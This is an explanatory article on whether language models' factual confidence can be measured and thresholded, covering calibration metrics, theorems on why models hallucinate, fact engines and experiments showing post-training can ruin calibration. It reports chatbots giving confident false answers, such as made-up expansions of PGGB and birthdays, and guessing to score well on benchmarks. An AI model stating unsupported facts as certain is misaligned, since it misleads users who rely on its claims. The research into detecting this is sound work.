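# Factual confidence in language models: whether it can be measured and thresholded, and how models can be joined to stores of facts

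## What a usable confidence level for facts would have to do

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement a *hallucination* when the model presents it as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. None answered "I don't know", and all three gave wrong answers, which were a gradient bandwidth, an investment fund and a group purchase.

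Tone doesn't show whether a statement is true, so a reader needs some other sign. The obvious candidate is *factual confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 attached to each statement and meant as the probability that the statement is true. A *claim* is a single statement whose truth someone could check, and a *threshold* is the confidence below which a system withholds a claim, flags it or checks it. *Abstention* is declining to answer at all.

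### Why the model's own probabilities are not enough

A language model computes probabilities for everything it writes, but what they measure depends on how developers make the model. They may not directly give the model's confidence in a fact.

The model predicts *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing any text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody marks the statements in the pretraining text as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

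*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025) describes two common steps. In the first, people write ideal answers to many prompts, and the developer trains the model on those pairs. In the second, people rate the model's outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards outputs predicted to rate highly. This process favours true answers to the extent that the raters recognise and prefer them.

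A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the question and everything written so far. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of that exact string of words:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

One fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a single wording can understate a model's confidence in the fact. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the question of France's capital. If the model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the two answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.9. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", the three probabilities stay the same, but the model is split mainly between two cities. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which strings mean the same thing, as well as their probabilities.

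Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that a model can rank a wrong answer first because the right answer's probability is split among different wordings. Total probability is fixed, so synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" reduce each other's share, and a wrong answer with only one natural wording can score higher than any single wording of a right answer with several.

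Length also distorts an answer's probability. If every token has probability 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.60 and a forty-token answer about 0.13, whether or not either is true. Practitioners often use an average per token instead. This has worked in practice, but Kuhn and colleagues found little theoretical justification for it.

Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each meaning removes the "It's Paris" problem, but the total is still the probability that the model will produce a particular answer. Researchers base what they call semantic calibration on this total. If the training text often named Sydney as the capital of Australia (an example adapted from Freiberger), "Sydney" would get a high probability under every wording despite being wrong. Token probabilities can be good evidence about truth where the training text is mostly right and covers the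 subject well, but how good they are has to be measured.

### How to measure a confidence score

Measurement requires a confidence level for each claim and a verdict on whether the claim was true. With enough of these pairs, one can ask two separate questions.

One is whether the numbers mean what they say. A score is *calibrated* if, among claims given 0.8, about 80% are true, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the claims into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

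ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

A value of zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the bins, which is one reason to report a second measure as well.

A usable confidence score would also have to separate true claims from false ones, a property called *discrimination*. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence does not change it.

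The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the real probability.

Two more quantities describe how a threshold performs. *Coverage* is the share of claims that pass it, and *selective risk* is the share of false claims among those that pass. Raising the threshold normally lowers both, and plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Neither quantity is very informative alone. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its coverage is zero and its selective risk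 is undefined.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a true claim scores 1 point, a false one loses L points and saying nothing scores 0. A claim with probability p of being true then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues use this rule to turn penalties into thresholds. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The rule works only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 0.9 confidence are true.

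### A calibrated score can be useless

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its scores which answers are right.

Suppose we apply a threshold to 1,000 claims, of which 850 are true. Signal A gives every claim a confidence of 0.85. Signal B gives 0.99 to 700 claims, of which 693 are true, and 0.52 to the other 300, of which 157 are true.

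| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.001 |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Coverage with a threshold of 0.9 | 0% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the claims that pass | undefined | 99% |

Signals A and B have the same calibration error. But with signal A, the user can only publish all 1,000 claims, including 150 errors, or publish nothing. With signal B and a cutoff of 0.9, the system publishes 700 claims, 7 of them wrong. If each correct claim earns 1 point and each error loses 9, publishing those 700 claims scores 693 − 63 = 630, while publishing all 1,000 scores −500.

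Signal B also has a drawback, because 157 of the 300 claims it withholds are true. The user will not see these unless a person or a second system checks the withheld claims.

Real scores can behave like signal A. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight ways of scoring a small, 2-billion-parameter model's answers to 10,705 questions, 81% of which it got right. One was *verbalised confidence*, a figure the model writes as part of its output. Its calibration error of 0.07 tied for the lowest of the eight, but its AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance, and no threshold on it brought the accepted answers to 90% accuracy. The scores took only eight distinct values and bunched near the overall accuracy.

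The method in the comparison that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones was a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output). The probe had an AUROC of 0.88, but its calibration error was 0.22, three times worse. With the threshold set for 95% accuracy, it let through 62.1% of the answers, compared with 22.7% or less for every other method.

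The probe's fault was also easier to repair. A standard rescaling, which stretches the scores without changing their order, cut its calibration error to 0.006, but no such rescaling can improve a bad ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nonetheless consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it doesn't show whether the scores themselves mean anything. They have a point, because the repair requires answers already marked right or wrong, and how well it works depends on how closely those answers resemble the ones the system will meet next. Without marked answers, a user who wants 99% accuracy cannot know where to set the threshold.

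AUROC also averages over every threshold, while a user who needs high accuracy cares only about the highest-ranked answers. In the same experiment, averaged token probabilities and three classifiers that used only the text all had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at the 95% accuracy target ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. For high-stakes use, coverage at a fixed accuracy is therefore more informative than AUROC.

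### Six tests for "usable"

A usable score therefore ranks true claims above false ones and is calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims scored at 80% are true. In practice, it must also stay reliable on new subjects, apply to individual claims, take little enough computation to run routinely, and be available to whoever has to act on it.

New subjects are a hard test for a confidence probe. When Alves and Vermeersch tried theirs on six question sets it had not trained on, its average AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.82, but its coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. That was despite choosing a new threshold using the new answers, which a real user could not do without marking them first. Part of the drop in coverage came from the model rather than the probe, since the model got only 65% of the new questions right. They tested one small model, mostly on questions whose answers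 were in a passage it had just read, so the exact figures will not carry over to large assistants. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether models have a general ability to judge their own answers or a separate one for each kind of task.

A confidence level has to attach to single claims because people ask these systems for texts that contain many of them. A biography of 300 words may contain forty claims, and one score of 0.9 for the whole text doesn't show which date is wrong. Even in short answers, it matters which words the score covers. The averaged token probabilities above reached their AUROC of 0.80 only when computed over the words of the answer itself, and fell to 0.64 over the entire output, including formatting and explanation.

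Some methods need more computation or labelled data than some users have. Asking a model the same question ten times and comparing the replies takes roughly ten times the computation, so Alves and Vermeersch left such methods out of their comparison. Their probe adds 2,305 parameters to the model and took under two minutes to fit once the activations had been collected, but it also needed about 88,000 questions with known answers. Such collections exist for reading comprehension, but someone would have to make one for a company's internal documents.

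The signals needed to measure a model's confidence are becoming less available to outsiders, who reach most leading models through a paid interface where the provider decides what to return besides text. Google's Gemini returned token probabilities up to version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting token probabilities from the frontier model Astra produces an error, which leaves only the confidence the model writes in its reply. Probes are even harder for outsiders to use, because they need the model's activations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures,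 so users cannot look up how far to trust these models' stated confidence.

### Fluent generators and fact engines

A confidence score is one way to keep a system from stating what it cannot support. Another is to build a system that states only what a checkable record supports and returns nothing when there is no record. *Fact engine* is a descriptive name for such a system. The records are kept in a *knowledge store*, a collection of documents or entries outside the model's weights that people can inspect, correct and cite.

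The difference shows when a question has no recorded answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint announced by OpenAI, reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. Suppose that no document available to the system gives the date. A model that continues the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" has to spread a total probability of 1 over the possible next tokens, and nearly everything that fits there is a date, so the model produces one. Post-training can make "I don't know" more likely, but that reply still competes with the others. A fact engine searches its store for a date of birth under that name, finds no entry and returns nothing.

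Thresholding a good confidence score would also stop a fluent generator from guessing a date. Each guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a calibrated score would be near 0.003, below any sensible threshold.

When the two designs do answer a question, the generator gives a number with each claim, while the fact engine gives a record that the user can open. But the fact engine cannot answer a question nobody has filed an entry for, even if a well-read person could easily infer the answer, and it repeats any errors in its store. Many practical systems combine the two designs. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, for example, finds relevant documents first and then has a language model write the answer from them.

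### Statements without a single truth value

All of these measures assume that someone can mark each claim true or false, but some statements are impossible to mark either way, at least as written.

Some statements go out of date. When Freiberger asked ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea in November 2025, it answered Malabo with 99% confidence and attributed the remaining 1% to the country's move to a new capital, Ciudad de la Paz. "The capital is Malabo" can become false, so it needs a date before anyone can score it.

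Some claims are vague ("the drug is fairly safe") or disputed among people who know the evidence ("Marconi invented radio"). Kalai and colleagues leave vague claims and edge cases out of their mathematics, and most benchmarks do the same by choosing questions with one short answer.

Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. If a question has two good answers, a model may assign each a probability of 0.5, the same score it might give when it lacks information. More training or a search might help with missing information, but neither will settle which of two people called John Smith the user meant.

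Some of these statements can be checked after a little rewording. "Malabo was the capital on 1 January 2020" and "the manufacturer's leaflet lists no serious side effects" are each either true or false, so a confidence score for them can be compared with how often such statements are right. A score for "fairly safe" can't be compared this way, because there is no definite test of whether the statement is right.

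## Mathematical results on why language models state false facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a well-fitted base model will make up certain kinds of facts, such as birthdays, even if every sentence in its training text is true. It will do so at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues derives this result from a more general theorem.

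These results are about how often a model produces false statements. The proofs are also somewhat informative about the separate question of whether a model's confidence could reveal which statements are false.

### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with judging one. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| standing for the number of texts in each. They then imagine a test made up of "Is this valid?" questions. Half the test items come from the training distribution, which by assumption contains only valid texts, and half are random picks from E. A language model can serve as the judge if we call a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The *misclassification rate* is the share of test items this rule gets wrong. Theorem 1 connects it to the model's own writing:

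error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is in E. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

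The proof deals separately with false texts that the judge accepts and valid texts that it rejects. The model gives each accepted false text a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 20% of the training distribution and therefore 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of 20% to texts that each have a probability of at most 1/|E|. The valid texts among these can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so nearly all of the 20% goes to errors.

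### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining lowers cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. If a model generates texts from above the 1/|E| line less often than they occur in the training distribution, multiplying their probabilities by a number s slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling can still lower the loss, so a model trained to a minimum should have a δ close to zero, assuming it is flexible enough to make roughly that adjustment.

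A small δ means that the model's output matches the training text in one respect, which is a much weaker property than calibrated confidence. Even a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show good calibration on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. This fits the argument, but Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration.

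### Facts seen exactly once

To calculate a number from Theorem 1, we need to know how many facts the model has no means of judging. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and eight of them belong to species that she saw only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 8/100. Statisticians call the true chance the *missing mass*.

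For facts, the equivalent of the birdwatcher's 8/100 is the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question in the training data, not counting "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove a formula in their supplement that implies that, with a probability of at least 99%, the singleton rate in a billion training examples is within 0.0004 of the missing mass.

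Theorem 3 applies this to *arbitrary facts*. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so nothing helps except having seen it. Since the unseen answers had no influence on training, we can imagine someone drawing them after training is over. The model's judgments about an unseen birthday are then no better than coin flips, and it gets half of those test items wrong on average. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 turns that half back into the whole missing mass. With a probability of at least 99%,

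error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.189 − δ

so a calibrated base model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%", slightly more than the formula gives. They also describe a simple calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data and otherwise spreads its guesses evenly over the possible dates. Its error rate is at most 0.20 − 0.20/365 + 13/√N ≈ 0.1999, which leaves almost no room for a stronger bound.

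The 20% is a share of training examples, which can be very different from the share of people. If eight out of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two strangers, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up in the training data.

The formula is informative only with a lot of data and many possible wrong answers. With a million examples, the bound for birthdays drops to about 0.077 − δ, and with 10,000 it is below zero and therefore uninformative. It is also uninformative for yes/no questions, where m is 1. Kalai and colleagues illustrate a separate theorem for multiple choice with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely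 out of" in the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. These errors occur because the model is too simple for the task, not because it lacks a fact, and Theorem 1 covers this cause too.

### What the later theorem adds

Kalai and Vempala's original result has much the same form. The rate of made-up facts is at least the seen-once share, minus miscalibration and some small corrections. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of all such posts describe something that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it writes about. But their setup has no prompts. The model produces documents, each with at most one fact, and has no way to say "I don't know".

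Kalai and colleagues add both. In Theorem 3, the bound holds even if the training text sometimes answers any question with "I don't know", so adding plenty of these answers does not fix the problem. A calibrated base model learns to say "I don't know" as often as the writers did. But whoever wrote the only obituary of a stranger knew the date of birth, so the model does not learn from that text to abstain when asked for it.

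*Innovation* (2026) drops the requirement that the missing mass be large. If there is any missing mass, a calibrated model must assign some probability to statements it never saw, and with high probability a fixed fraction of that probability falls on false statements.

### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran an experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite as largely confirming the theory. They built records from a film database, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more than others to control the share that appeared exactly once. They then trained simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. As the share of records appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about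 0% to about 50%.

The effect is in the predicted direction, but the slope is about half what a perfectly calibrated model would show. Miscalibration rose along with the seen-once share, and higher miscalibration lowers the bound, which could account for the difference. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly, because the size of the effects varied a good deal with the model and the data. They treated the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effects.

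They also tested the miscalibration term by making models worse calibrated. They fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, repeating a random few of them. For T5-Small, a 2019-era model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut made-up facts by about 40%. The same treatment increased made-up facts in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots. Those models improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start. So miscalibration can reduce false statements, as the theorem allows, but it does not always do so. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

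### How realistic the assumptions are

Assuming error-free training data does not weaken the result. Real training text contains falsehoods, and a model that copies them will make more errors than the minimum given by the bound.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters more. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary, but a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name, or the rough date of an event from other events. Kalai and Vempala say that there is no statistical reason to hallucinate on facts that follow rules, such as sums, or on facts that appear many times. References to books and articles should belong to the second group, since they appear on publishers' sites, CVs and reading lists, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. The seen-once theorem doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that models store titles less reliably than a database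 would.

Theorem 3 also assumes that users ask about each subject as often as the training data covers it. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption fails. That seems right if users ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about celebrities would see fewer errors than the bound predicts. The theorem bounds what an algorithm can learn from its N examples, so it does not apply to a system that looks up the date in a register.

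The remaining assumption is that δ is small, and a system that violates it can avoid stating falsehoods. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training and evaluation incentives rather than an inherent defect of language models. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the example of a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, so by Theorem 1 it must have a large δ.

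Suppose, for example, that the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, and the model has seen the answers to 80% of the questions it gets. A calibrated base model gives each known date a probability of 1 and, for the other questions, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, so it is wrong 19.9% of the time. If post-training replaces every guess with "I don't know", the error rate falls to zero. Responses above the probability threshold, which is 1/364 for birthdays, now make up all of the model's output but only 80% of the training distribution. δ therefore rises from 0 to 0.20, and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero.

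The model no longer imitates its training text, but its confidence is still sound. The base model in this example already had a perfect confidence score, since any threshold between 1/365 and 1 would let through 80% of the answers, all of them correct. A calibrated base model has to produce errors, but its probabilities may still show exactly where they are.

A real model, however, might give a wrong date a high probability, for instance because it is the birthday of a namesake. Theorem 3 also allows for this, since it limits only the total number of errors. Experiments are needed to determine how well the probabilities of real models separate true answers from false ones.

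A low error rate doesn't guarantee good confidence scores either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence, which gives it the largest possible calibration error.

Assistants still guess after post-training, even though they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

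### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They assume that every question has exactly one correct output, given by a "ground truth" function f. They say a model hallucinates if, no matter how long it is trained, its output differs from f's on at least one question.

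Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, including every stage of each model's training, and all possible questions. They then define f so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

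The proof is sound, but it chooses the facts after the models' answers are fixed. It shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but not how accurate a given model is in ours. A computer with unlimited storage could correctly return every birthday ever recorded, and the theorem would still hold because the computer would give wrong answers for some other function f. Tasks that take too long for any model with a limited running time are a more concrete limit. One example is listing all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, but few factual questions are of this kind.

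Xu and colleagues make two concessions that bring them closer to Kalai and colleagues than their title suggests. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count a refusal as a mismatch with f. They also say their main theorem does not apply to a model that uses an external database, because it then learns about f from something other than training examples.

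They do conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its answers. This result rules out a self-check that works perfectly in every possible world, but it gives no error rate, so it is compatible with a confidence score that is right 99.9% of the time on the questions people ask.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this objection precise. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, infinitely many questions come after question 20, but the chance of getting one of them is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of an error as low as one likes, even for the function f that Xu and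 colleagues construct.

The algorithm in their proof is a "rote memorizer", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so enough data will cover nearly everything that people ask. The amount needed is enormous, because 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that, without further assumptions about language, no algorithm could manage with much less data in the worst case. They aim only to show that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm and not the diagonal argument.

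This is consistent with Theorem 3. For a given amount of training data, the memorizer fails on questions it has not seen, and the probability of being asked one of these is the missing mass. More data can reduce the missing mass, but no real training set eliminates it.

### When a program can detect hallucinations

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a separate program could tell if a model hallucinates. This is closer to the problem of a confidence score. Their detector is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but is not told which world is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and it can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each step it gives a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood.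 It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict is always correct.

They prove that such a detector exists only if a program could work out from the same true statements which world is the real one. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed, in work published between 1967 and 1980, that this is impossible for most collections of worlds. Suppose the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the statements up to some number are true. The model produces all of them. After seeing that statements 1 to 50 are true, the detector cannot tell whether statement 51 is false or is true but hasn't come up yet, so either verdict would be wrong in some world that fits the evidence.

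If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback. They also cite a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 and trained on a model's internal activations for sentences marked correct or incorrect. It outperformed methods based on the model's probabilities.

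But the positive result is limited, because the labels eventually cover every possible statement. A detector can succeed by checking whether the model would produce each statement labelled false. It doesn't have to generalise from labelled statements to new ones, which is the purpose of a confidence score. The theorem also sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs.

The negative result concerns a detector that must reach a single yes-or-no verdict on everything the model could produce, so one undetected falsehood makes the verdict wrong. A confidence score can make some mistakes and still be useful, as long as it ranks most true claims above most false ones. Karbasi and colleagues' theorems don't show whether such a score is possible.

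## Experiments with token probabilities and repeated answers

The theorems do not show how well a real model's probabilities separate true answers from false ones. Researchers have tested this mainly by reading the probability the model gives to particular words, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports early experiments of this kind, run at Anthropic on base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The first experiments used multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, so different wordings can't split its probability. When the prompt listed the options, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of exams. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse,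 which suggests that the models were better at comparing listed answers than at rejecting all of them.

For open questions, the researchers used a measure called *P(True)*. After the model wrote an answer, they showed it the question and the answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were mostly close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the rest. Showing the model five of its own answers for comparison helped further, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

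A second measure, *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether the model will answer a question correctly. The estimate is made before the model writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and recorded the share that were correct. They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict that share from the question. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

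It generally did less well on other kinds of task. The version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, though it reached 0.93 on arithmetic. Its calibration on these tasks was often poor, usually because the scores were too low. Adding the last-word task and others to the training raised the AUROC on that task from 0.61 to 0.85, so the weakness was at least partly due to the training data.

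### Measuring confidence by repetition

In the Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the frequency of an answer is a calibrated measure of confidence in it. They asked each question 50 times at a *temperature* of 1. Temperature controls randomness, and at 1 the model picks each token with exactly the probability it computed.

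They then grouped the 50 replies by meaning. For most maths questions, a program compared the final answers. For trivia, a second language model reduced each reply to a short answer and judged which answers agreed. *Semantic confidence* is the share of replies in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 0.7, and the model is calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of questions with that confidence.

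More than 650 of these tests covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition maths. The models answered either in a word or phrase or in a full sentence. On the maths sets only, some tests instead had them write out their reasoning before answering.

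### Why a base model might be calibrated

Pretraining scores a model on tokens and never on the meaning of a whole answer, so it isn't obvious that semantic confidence should be calibrated at all. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with an argument like the one that makes δ small in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Suppose that on all the questions where a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the total probability of every wording of the top answer to 0.6, and scaling up everything else to fill the gap, would reduce the average loss on those questions by

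0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn.

A model writes one token at a time, so to produce fewer "Paris" answers it has to change its first token, before it has settled on a wording. It can only do this if its internal state already carries information about which answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment takes little extra computation when that information is available. The further claim, that training will find an adjustment that takes so little computation, is a conjecture with partial proofs.

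To test the conjecture, they trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a school maths question alone, which final answers the model would give and how often, a task that needs no information about the correct answer. Where the prediction was easy, the model was also well calibrated. Predictions and calibration were both poor when the model wrote out its reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

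### The three findings

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size.

Post-training often destroyed this calibration, and so did *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, had these calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 (the measure is a smoothed version of ECE):

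| Style of answer | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017–0.030 | 0.941–0.951 |
| Full sentence | 0.017–0.031 | 0.490–0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.202–0.230 | 0.099–0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is wrong on about 95% of the questions. The base versions of these models may also get most competition problems wrong when they have to answer immediately, but their replies vary, so their semantic confidence is low. Because the error is so large, the post-trained models may also have had trouble with the required format.

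With chain of thought, the base models were underconfident. On school maths, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others, because separate attempts at the reasoning went wrong in different ways. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on competition maths. Nakkiran and colleagues did not try chain of thought on the two factual sets. Their explanation for the miscalibration is that a model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. This applies less obviously to a date or a name, which a model may be able to produce at once.

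### Which part of post-training does the damage

The best-known evidence about post-training comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the before-and-after charts that Kalai and Vempala reprint. The charts use GPT-4's probabilities for the letters A to D on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. OpenAI also found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training seems to have changed GPT-4's probabilities much more than its ability to pick the right answer.

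Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests that particular training stages harm calibration. Training on ideal answers uses the same loss as pretraining, which penalises a probability that doesn't match the real frequency. Reinforcement learning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lack this penalty and push probability towards whichever answer earns the reward. In a comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one trained on ideal answers were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using identical data for each method.

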